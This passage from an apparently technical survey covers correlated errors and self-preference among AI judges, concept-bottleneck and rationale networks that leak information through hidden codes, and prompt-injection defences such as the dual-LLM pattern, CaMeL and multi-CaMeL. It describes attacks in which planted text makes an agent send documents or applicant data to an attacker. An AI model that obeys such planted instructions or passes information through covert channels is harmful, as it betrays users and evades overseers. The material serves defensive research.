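A checker may repeat the drafting model's errors even if it is a different model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer in two large collections of multiple-choice results. The first covers 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, against 33 percent for random choices. The second covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. There, the average was 42.3 percent, against 12.7 percent for random choices.

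Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more plausible than others, and even unrelated models might choose them. But that doesn't explain why some pairs of models agree more than others. Models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture.

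Recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula converts such a correlation, ρ, into the number of independent judges that would carry the same amount of evidence as n real ones:

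n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 3 and ρ = 0.56, the result is 1.4. Three companies' models agreeing is therefore worth less than two independent opinions.

Larger panels help surprisingly little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. By the same formula, the nine were worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The human majority may be debatable on some of those items. Varying the prompt adds even less than varying the model. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, and errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

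By contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1 percent on research tasks and 20.6 percent on coding tasks. Some judges were strict and others permissive, so they made different errors. These figures are hard to compare with a correlation, though. If overlap means shared errors as a fraction of all errors made by either judge, the errors of two independent judges that are each wrong 10 percent of the time would overlap by only about 5 percent.

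### Judges that favour similar models

Shared errors also distort the scores that one model gives another. A judge without an answer key marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a similarity score that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

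Expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were independent. On yes/no questions, two such models, each right 90 percent of the time, would agree on 82 percent of them (both right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent). If they actually agree on 91 percent, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full version of κ also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, and counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

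The team put 8,707 questions to 39 models, both as multiple choice and as free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judge models. The judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the team controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, correct 71 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B correct 67 percent of the time, although Qwen2.5-7B's true accuracy was 41 percent and Llama's was 51 percent.

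Goel and colleagues also found, in a study of 130 models, that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when they come from different developers. If this trend continues, the models best able to check a strong model's work will also be the most likely to share its mistakes. The evidence is correlational, and the cause is still unclear.

Jin and colleagues found a similar preference in single models. All six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, with the odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, even though nobody told them who wrote each answer. This could mean that models recognise and favour their own work. A simpler explanation is that other models' errors include some on questions the model can answer, while its own errors are all on questions it got wrong.

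*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation on earlier findings of self-preference by replacing a judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge often voted for that answer too, which accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference. Most of the self-preference therefore arises because the judge doesn't know the answer, and hiding the author's identity can't fix that.

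### What makes a check more independent

Majority voting can reduce failures even when programs share some of their errors. Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible group of three of their 48 programs, which cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that voting among three or five programs achieved 43 to 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would allow, and less than 30 percent when one model had written all the programs.

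Reviews similarly benefit from a mixture of models. In Song's experiment, one review by the original model in a fresh session and one by a different model together found 56.7 percent of the planted errors, while two fresh reviews by the original model found 42.7 percent. But the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may come from that model's ability rather than its difference from the original.

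The most independent panel is not always the most accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models correlate at only 0.07 with those of small open models. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9, and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. But a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3 percent, although it was equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

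A checker can also be given a narrower question. In MirageCheck, a method from Jin and colleagues, a model produces a rival to its accepted answer and names the visible detail that would decide between the two. A fresh call then examines the image for that detail without seeing either answer. MirageCheck's rate of accepting wrong answers was 14.6 percentage points lower than that of the best method that only hid the original answer.

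None of these methods gives a model a fact it never learned. In the biography tests, Chain-of-Verification scored 71.4 percent overall, against 61.6 percent for PerplexityAI, a system that looks up documents, but PerplexityAI did better on facts about the most obscure people.

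## Networks trained to pass on only named concepts or selected words

Factored decomposition and Chain-of-Verification use prompts to connect language models that are already trained. Engineers can also build a system from smaller neural networks and train them together to get the final answer right as often as possible. This training rewards passing any information that helps the receiving network, including information the interface was meant to exclude, so the networks can learn to use the interface as a hidden channel.

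### How a concept bottleneck works

A concept bottleneck model consists of two networks. The concept network takes an input, such as a photograph, and estimates the probability that each concept on a human-written list is present. The label network receives only these estimates and predicts the answer from them. The design appeals to overseers because a person can read the estimates behind an answer and correct any that are wrong.

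*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested such models on 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species, using 112 concepts for features such as wing colour and beak shape. In one of these models, strong sunlight might make a raven's wings look grey, so that the concept network gives "black wings" a score of 0.10 and the label network predicts a grey bird. A birdwatcher can change that score to 1, and the label network's prediction can then change to "raven".

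Suppose that no concept on the list separates ravens from crows. If the scores carried only the concepts, the label network could not tell the two species apart. But the concept network receives the photograph and may be able to distinguish them. If it scores "black wings" at 0.99 for crows and 0.95 for ravens, a human reader takes both scores as a yes, while the label network can identify the species from the second decimal place. Researchers call this leakage. The extra information passes through the permitted interface, as it does in the figures on Lampson's bill.

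A score between 0 and 1 with two decimal places, such as 0.83, has 101 possible values, so it can carry up to 6.7 bits, while a yes or no can carry only 1. Rounding both 0.99 and 0.95 to "yes" erases the difference between them. The rounded scores can still carry extra information, because 112 yes/no scores can carry up to 112 bits and identifying one of 200 species takes fewer than 8 bits.

### Why joint training encourages leakage

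Joint training adjusts both networks at once to maximize

λ log p(c | x) + log p(y | x)

where x is the photograph, c its correct concepts and y its species. The number λ sets how much accurate concepts count relative to the right species. With λ at 1 and natural logarithms, lowering "black wings" from 0.99 to 0.95 on a raven costs about 0.04 in the first term. If the label network can then recognise the raven instead of guessing between two equally likely species, the second term gains about 0.69. Training therefore favours the code, and a smaller λ makes it cheaper still.

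One alternative, sequential training, finishes training the concept network before training the label network on its scores. The other, independent training, trains the label network on the correct yes/no value for each concept, so it cannot learn a code from the concept network's scores.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, blamed leakage on joint training. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, then showed that sequential training leaks too. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. Their two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the correct value of both was always no. A label network that received no information beyond the concepts should have told odd from even 50 percent of the time, but theirs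 was right 69 percent of the time.

The scores carried extra information because each one depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between, say, 4s and other digits. Some digits look more like a 4 than others, so the score reveals something about their shape. The scores for "is a 4" tracked the main direction in which the images varied, and an image's position along that direction is enough to predict whether its digit is odd or even with 86 percent accuracy. Training had not rewarded the concept network for helping with this task, but the label network learned to use the extra information.

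Joint training made the effect much larger when a concept was missing. In another test, the label depended on whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Mahinpei and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Knowing only whether each of those two numbers is positive allows an AUC of at most 0.875, but the jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also carried information about the third number. Adding an extra, unnamed score did not reliably remove this information from the named ones.

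Yes/no scores reduce the problem. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a test on artificial data whose concepts had no bearing on the answer. Accuracy was high with scores between 0 and 1, but near 50 percent with yes/no scores. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes/no concepts captured more about the digit images than they had expected.

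### What leakage does to corrections

Havasi and colleagues compared the training methods on the bird images, counting a model's concept predictions as correct only if it got all 112 concepts right for the same image.

| Scores passed on | Training | All concepts right (%) | Species right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Independent | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| 0 to 1 | Sequential | 46.1 | 73.9 |
| 0 to 1 | Joint, λ = 1 | 47.7 | 75.4 |
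| 0 to 1 | Joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| 0 to 1 | Joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Yes/no | Independent | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Yes/no, each predicted in light of earlier ones | Independent | 81.4 | 81.7 |

With λ at 0.01, the model almost never got every concept right but still identified the species correctly 82.1 percent of the time. The label network could use the concept scores, but they no longer reliably described the bird.

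Leakage also meant that an overseer who corrected a leaky model's concept scores would make its answers less accurate. As the team replaced more of the scores with correct values, the sequentially and jointly trained models got worse at naming the species, because each correction erased some of the leaked information. They still made mistakes when every concept was correct. The independently trained models improved with corrections, whether their scores were yes/no or between 0 and 1.

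Some differences in the table have causes other than leakage. The yes/no models had a larger label network and trained for at least 150 passes through the data, compared with 60 for the others. This may explain why the two independently trained models without the sequential prediction differ by 20 points on concepts, although training did not reward leakage in either.

Switching to yes/no scores lowered species accuracy by 3.2 points compared with the best joint model. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) attributes such drops to the separation itself, since the two networks can't exchange information during training. Havasi and colleagues instead attributed the drop to a concept network that predicts each concept separately and so can't represent the fact that fur and scales exclude each other. Predicting the concepts one after another reduced the gap to 1.0 point, which suggests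 that separation was not the main cause here. On hospital records, where the task was to compute a patient's warning score, the same change raised accuracy from 46.6 to 48.5 percent, slightly above the best leaky model. It also made each pass through the data take about six times as long.

For lists that lack important concepts, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unnamed yes/no scores. It carries the missing information openly, and an operator can make predictions without it. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) objects that a side channel gives up interpretability and the ability to correct the model. In Havasi and colleagues' tests, corrections still worked, although on the bird dataset they were less effective when the model had trained with only one or two groups of named concepts. However, people cannot interpret the unnamed scores as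 they can the named concepts.

### Measuring leakage, and defending some of it

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the label that the exact scores add to the yes/no values:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here c stands for the yes/no values, ĉ for the exact scores, and H for the remaining uncertainty about the label y. If crows and ravens are equally common and the yes/no values don't distinguish them, 1 bit of uncertainty remains. If the exact scores do distinguish them, the leakage is 1 bit.

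*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage as the extra information a predicted concept gives about the label, beyond what the concept's true value gives. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept with several numbers, scored 0.098, and a probabilistic design scored 0.108. An energy-based design had the lowest score, 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image and bypasses its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore evidence of confinement only if the concepts are the only route to the answer. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

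*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández Lobato and Ortega, 2025) makes the more basic criticism that training a score to predict a concept does not stop the score from carrying other information. It describes restricting scores to yes or no as an ad hoc way of imposing the limit that the word "bottleneck" implies.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Real concept lists are usually incomplete, so a model may need extra information to be accurate and to respond well to corrections, and the evidence that leakage makes models harder to interpret is often inconclusive. Espinosa Zarlenga calls the useful kind benign leakage and proposes a training objective that encourages it without sacrificing accuracy or the response to corrections. This is a reasonable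 aim for a diagnostic tool, but allowing leakage removes the assurance that only the named concepts reach the label network.

### Selecting words that signal the answer

A related design passes on only part of the original input. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), one network selects a few words from a text, and another predicts the answer from those words alone. The two networks train together, with an objective that rewards correct predictions and favours short, connected phrases. The selected words are supposed to explain the prediction.

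The selector processes the whole text, however, so its choice of words can convey information about the rest of the text. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) describes a selector that passes on the first word of a positive review and the first two words of a negative one. The predictor only has to count the words to classify the review, so this is another implicit flow.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the effect in *Have We Learned to Explain?* They trained an existing system, L2X, on images of handwritten digits and let its selector pass only one of each image's 784 pixels to the predictor. The predictor still identified the digit correctly 96.0 percent of the time, because the selector had in effect recognised the digit itself and encoded it in the pixel's position. A choice among 784 positions can carry more than 9 bits, and identifying one of ten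 digits takes only 3.3.

To expose the code, the team trained a separate evaluator on randomly selected pixels, so that it learned how pixels relate to digits but not what L2X's choices meant. Given L2X's selections, it was right 11.4 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. The evaluator was trained on selections of around half the pixels, so its low score may partly reflect being given only one. Even so, one pixel's brightness could hardly identify ten digits with 96 percent accuracy.

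A selector can also use a fact without passing it on. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. An abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, makes a heart scan the relevant evidence, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more relevant. A selector can use the troponin level to choose which image to pass on, but leave out the level itself. The predictor can then infer from the choice of image whether the level was abnormal, but a person reading the explanation won't see that troponin mattered.

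### Remedies for selection codes

Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor only on random selections, so it can't learn a private code with the selector. On the digits, REAL-X reached 93.8 percent accuracy, compared with 97.8 percent for a model that saw the full image. The separate evaluator reached 86.7 percent accuracy using REAL-X's selections. Two radiologists ranked the selections that four methods made on 50 chest X-rays. REAL-X had the best average rank, 1.08, and the next method had 2.29.

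*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the words a selector rejects can still be used to predict the answer. The selector could pass on about eight words from each review of a beer's appearance. One version first predicted from the full review whether it was positive, then used that prediction to choose the words. The main predictor reached 87.0 percent accuracy with the selected words, against 87.1 percent with the full text. But a network trained on the rejected words reached 85.8 percent, so those words still contained most of the evidence. The researchers then trained the selector against a network that predicted the answer from the rejected words. This lowered accuracy on the rejected words to 73.6 percent and the main predictor's accuracy by 1.7 points.

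That method pushes the selector to include the evidence, but it can't make the predictor use that evidence. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* points out that a selector could pass on every relevant word along with one or two opening words that serve as a signal, and the predictor could rely on the signal alone.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, train an attacker to find selections that make the predictor choose the wrong class, then train the predictor to treat those selections as uninformative. In nine settings with beer reviews, this never reduced the basic system's accuracy and always made the selected words match human choices better. When the system selected about 10 percent of the words in reviews of appearance, accuracy rose from 79.7 to 82.8 percent. The team used one random seed for all the text experiments, so small gains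 could be due to chance.

### Language models connected by prompts

These networks are small, and each learned a single task from a large set of correct answers. Language models connected only by prompts aren't trained on each other's messages in this way, so the connection puts no comparable pressure on them to develop a private code. A model that answers an isolated sub-question learned to read from ordinary text, which makes it more like Jethani and colleagues' evaluator than like L2X's predictor. In factored decomposition, information also leaked without a private code. We therefore can't infer from the concept and selection experiments how often prompted models would use hidden channels.

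The comparison is closer if developers train several language models together and reward them for a correct joint answer, because the incentive is then similar. A paragraph of free text can carry far more information than 112 yes/no scores, which is one reason researchers also look for hidden messages in written reasoning. Freezing the sending model might not prevent leakage. In the digit experiment, the label network learned to extract information from the concept network's scores after the concept network had finished training.

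## Two models, one of which never reads untrusted text

In the concept and selection experiments, information leaked because the receiving network was given something that varied with the withheld input, such as a score or a pixel's position. In Willison's email assistant, the privileged model gets only a variable name in place of the email, and that name is the same whatever the email contains. Someone who plants instructions in the email therefore can't choose the assistant's actions, but can still corrupt a value that one of those actions uses. CaMeL, a later system from Google DeepMind, adds checks on those values.

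### The email example, message by message

In Willison's example, the controller carries every message needed to summarize the latest email. The sender of the email can influence only some of these messages.

| Step | Message | Can the sender influence it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The controller passes the user's request to the privileged model | No |
| 2 | The privileged model asks for the latest email, under the name VAR1 | No |
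| 3 | The mail tool returns the email's text, and the controller stores it | Yes |
| 4 | The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1 | No |
| 5 | The controller replaces the name with the text and prompts the quarantined model | Yes |
| 6 | The quarantined model returns a summary, which the controller stores as VAR2 | Yes |
| 7 | The controller tells the privileged model that the summary is ready | No |
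| 8 | The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2 | No |
| 9 | The controller shows the summary to the user | Yes |

If the email contains an order to delete the mailbox, the quarantined model might write a deletion command in step 6. But the controller acts only on the privileged model's commands, so it stores this output as text, and the user sees a strange summary.

The summary in step 9 can still do harm. Willison points out that it could contain a link whose address carries private data, or an image that sends such data out as soon as it is displayed. He would therefore forbid outbound links and images wherever untrusted text might mix with private data. A summary could also persuade the user to copy private data into another website, even if the quarantined model has no tools.

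### Answers from a fixed list

Sometimes the privileged model needs to know something about an email before it can choose the next step. Willison allows one exception for this, in which the quarantined model sorts the text into a fixed set of categories and the controller passes on the answer after checking that it exactly matches one of them. If the categories are "invoice", "meeting" and "other", the sender might cause the wrong choice but can't send the privileged model an instruction. The answer carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of information.

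The safety of longer formats is harder to judge. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, suggest that a coding assistant could read outside documentation through a quarantined model that returns only a formal description of the software, with names of at most 30 characters. They think a planted instruction is unlikely to survive strict enough formatting. Willison (2025), in a blog post reviewing the paper under the same title, is less sure, because 30 characters are enough to spell out a command. A 30-character name made of letters, digits and underscores can carry about 179 bits.

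In 2023, Willison called the two-model design "pretty bad". It would make assistants much more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and it would still leave users open to persuasion. Nobody had a reliable way to let a single model both read untrusted text and use tools, so Willison published the design anyway and asked readers to share anything better.

### A document for Bob

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a weakness that Willison had not noticed. Willison (2025) reviews their paper in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In the paper's main example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name. The privileged model plans five steps: find the notes, extract the document's name, extract the address,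 fetch the document and send it. The quarantined model does the two extractions because the notes may contain untrusted text.

An attacker who can write in the notes can't add a sixth step, but can plant an instruction that makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant then carries out the five planned steps and sends the document to the attacker. The attacker could also change the document's name, so that Bob receives a different file.

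Computer scientists distinguish control flow (which actions run, and in what order) from data flow (the values those actions use). Separating the models protects control flow but not data flow, as Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) supports both points with machine-checked results. In the two-model design, a planted instruction can't add a tool call, but it can make the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply that the plan then sends. A version of the design that tags its values blocks this leak.

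How much an attacker can do depends on where each value comes from. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a request to send today's schedule to the user's boss, in which the plan contains the boss's address. An instruction planted in a calendar entry could change the message's content but not its recipient.

### How CaMeL checks the values

CaMeL stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". Its privileged model writes the whole plan as a program, in a restricted form of Python, before any tool returns data. A simplified program for Bob's document might look like this:

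```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
address  = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", notes)
name     = ask_quarantined("Find the document Bob wants", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software like Willison's controller, runs the program and calls the tools. It tags every value with where the value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). These tags are the "capabilities" in the system's name. The interpreter also tracks which values each new value depends on. Since `address` comes from `notes`, it is untrusted if the notes are.

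Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that takes the proposed call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call with a reason. In Willison's account, a policy might let the assistant send email without approval to addresses the user has already marked as trusted. For any other address, the system can ask the user to approve the message. Another policy might refuse to send a private document to anyone outside its list of permitted readers. These policies would catch the attacker's address and some wrong documents. But if Bob may read both files, neither stops the assistant from sending him the wrong one.

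The tags record where a value came from but not whether it is correct. Bob's real address is tagged untrusted if it comes from untrusted notes, even when nobody has tampered with them. Garby and colleagues modelled a CaMeL-style agent that sent the correct message despite a planted instruction, but the recipient's address was still labelled untrusted. CaMeL may therefore ask for approval when nothing is wrong.

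Untrusted values can also influence which part of the program runs. A program might accept an invitation if the quarantined model classifies it as concerning a certain project, and decline it otherwise. The invitation's author can then affect which branch runs, although the privileged model wrote both branches. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, note that this violates noninterference but not CaMeL's weaker guarantee that untrusted data can't add a new path to the program. They also note that CaMeL's tracking misses some implicit flows.

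This influence matters more for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents and found that a deceptive web page could lead the quarantined model to misreport what was on the screen, and so send the program down a branch meant for another situation. Policies are little help here because a click at certain coordinates doesn't have a clear meaning, as a call to send an email does. The click might log in or delete a file, depending on what is there. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the quarantined model's reports against the page's code and against a second model, but neither check reliably stopped their attacks.

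Writing the plan down in advance has other advantages. The privileged model needs only the user's request, so a smaller quarantined model could read the private data on the user's own machine, without the company that runs the privileged model seeing it. Software can also inspect the plan before any of it runs. CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, and can't easily express a rule such as "resolve or escalate every incident before finishing". Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, checks such rules against the whole program before it runs. If a security team's plan would disconnect a computer without the required approval, CaMeLoT reports the problem to the privileged model, which can add the missing step. CaMeL alone would refuse the call only when the program reached it, after the earlier steps had run.

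### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat systems. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that CaMeL solved 77 percent of them, against 84 percent for an undefended system. None of the attacks that CaMeL is meant to prevent succeeded. On the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that CaMeL used the most tokens of all the defences it compares. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL was significantly slower than defences that filter text or adjust the prompt.

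The loss was only 7 points partly because of the choice of tasks. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, counted only 6 AgentDojo tasks that require an agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. If the user asks the assistant to pay the bill in a named file, for example, the assistant can plan both steps before opening the file. Li and colleagues wrote 60 longer tasks that all require replanning and include helpful instructions from outside sources, such as a checkout page's request that the customer log in first. CaMeL did much worse on this benchmark, and *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a rival defence, reports that CaMeL completed none of the tasks.

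Results on AgentDojo vary too. *SecureClaw* (2026), another rival's paper, reports that in one run an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. Rivals have little reason to tune a competitor's system carefully, but a team that includes one of CaMeL's designers also found a large drop in task success. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave five models 112 industrial maintenance tasks that several agents had to complete together. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

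Most failures in those tests happened because the privileged model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds a file missing can look elsewhere, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already includes that step. The privileged model also has to know the format of each tool's results in advance, so the team added full descriptions of these formats to the tools.

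Operating a computer through its screen requires far longer plans. Foerster and colleagues' programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls for AgentDojo. The researchers report keeping up to 57 percent of a leading model's performance on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the separation. That figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, it was 28 percent.

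Whether the protection justifies its drawbacks depends partly on how well models resist planted instructions without it. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks against each model without CaMeL, 36.1 percent succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. They caution that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak, since a large public competition produced successful attacks on every leading model tested. Attackers also succeed more often when they can retry. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests on an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, in which the success rate rose from 4.7 percent with one attempt to 63.0 percent with a hundred.

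CaMeL's results also come mostly from fixed sets of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues warn that earlier defences, which relied on models or filters to recognise attacks, looked strong on fixed sets too. When one team tested twelve of those defences against attackers who adapted to them, the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve. CaMeL's protection of control flow does not depend on these tests, because the privileged model never sees the attacker's text. The tests matter more for judging what an attacker can achieve by corrupting values or persuading the user to approve an action.

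### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that any general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for particular applications, where designers can restrict what the agent does without making it useless. They argue that once a model has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They describe six patterns for ensuring this. Willison's design is the fourth, and CaMeL is an example of the fifth.

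| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change the content of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Get its own document misclassified |
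| Dual LLM | The privileged model handles untrusted text only by variable name | Corrupt the value of a variable |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Corrupt a value, unless a policy blocks its use |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the query that the model made from the prompt |

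The last pattern protects against users themselves. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and include an instruction to offer a huge discount. The system turns the request into a database query and deletes the customer's words before the model writes a reply from the query's results.

One of the paper's ten case studies is an assistant that screens CVs, like the one in David C's example. If one model reads all the CVs together, a hidden line in one could make the model favor its author or ignore everyone who worked for a certain company. With map-reduce, a separate model call reads each CV and returns a score or a few predetermined facts, such as years of experience. The system then ranks the candidates from these answers. A hidden line can still inflate its author's score, as can a false claim, but neither affects how the assistant reads the other CVs.

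Recruiters may also want a written explanation, which requires the dual-model pattern. The privileged model reads the job advertisement and writes a template, for example that candidate X is best because they have Y more years of experience than the others. Quarantined models extract the years from each CV, and an ordinary program does the subtraction and fills in Y. A line planted in a CV could make Y too large. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that showing the source of each figure could help the recruiter check it.

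### When one agent is another's user

Willison's design and CaMeL both trust whatever the user enters, including text that an attacker tricked the user into pasting. The assumption that the user's input is safe also fails, less obviously, when several agents work together, because an agent that instructs another takes the user's place and is trusted as the user would be.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One searched a database, one sent notifications, and an orchestrator gave instructions to both. The user asked the orchestrator to send a summary of the job applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The privileged models of the orchestrator and the database agent never received this instruction, and their programs did not change. But the orchestrator's program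 inserted the summary, which included the planted instruction, into its request to the notification agent. That agent's privileged model treated the request as its user's words and added a step that emailed the data to the outside address.

The guarantee failed for the system as a whole even though it held for each agent. The team's fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's privileged model gets only the names of the data. Across the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time with no defence, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL reduced the success rate on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

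### People who tire of approving actions

Some requests require untrusted text to trigger an action. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of asking an assistant to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. CaMeL asks the user to endorse the action, which adds another message for the user to approve and gives an attacker a chance to deceive them.

Willison expected in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, which he called dialog fatigue. According to his review, CaMeL's designers acknowledge this problem and also that someone has to write and maintain the policies. More permissive policies would mean fewer questions for users but let more attacks through. Experience doesn't remove the risk. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

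Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that the difficulty of reviewing an action depends on the device. A user can check a draft email fairly easily on a desktop computer, but not through a voice assistant. Even a careful reader might miss data that an attacker has hidden in invisible characters. The assistant could ask the user fewer questions by exempting messages to colleagues, but an attacker might use such a message to ask a colleague to approve something dangerous. Recording where each value came from may help, because a user could then see that an address came from the meeting notes and not the contact list. Neither Willison nor Beurer-Kellner and colleagues measured how often users of such assistants approve harmful actions.

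Google's Chrome browser uses a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, to check actions. Google described the feature in December 2025 (Gülen, 2025, *Google details security guardrails for Chrome's new AI agents*) and says that the dual-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired it. But in Chrome the main planning model still reads web pages, and the isolated model only reviews its proposals. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only metadata about a proposed action and can veto any action that doesn't fit the user's goal. Because the planner reads web pages, it can respond to what it finds there, which CaMeL's privileged model can't do. However, a page can also influence which actions the planner proposes, so the protection depends on how well the critic judges them.

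## Labels that travel with the data in Microsoft's FIDES

Unlike CaMeL, which fixes its whole program in advance, the Microsoft system FIDES, presented by Costa and colleagues in 2025, keeps the more usual arrangement, in which a planner (a model and the software that assembles its context) chooses each tool call after receiving the result of the previous one. To make this safe, FIDES attaches a label to every piece of data. Ordinary software uses the labels to decide what the planner may see without losing permissions and which of its tool calls may run.

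### How labels attach and combine

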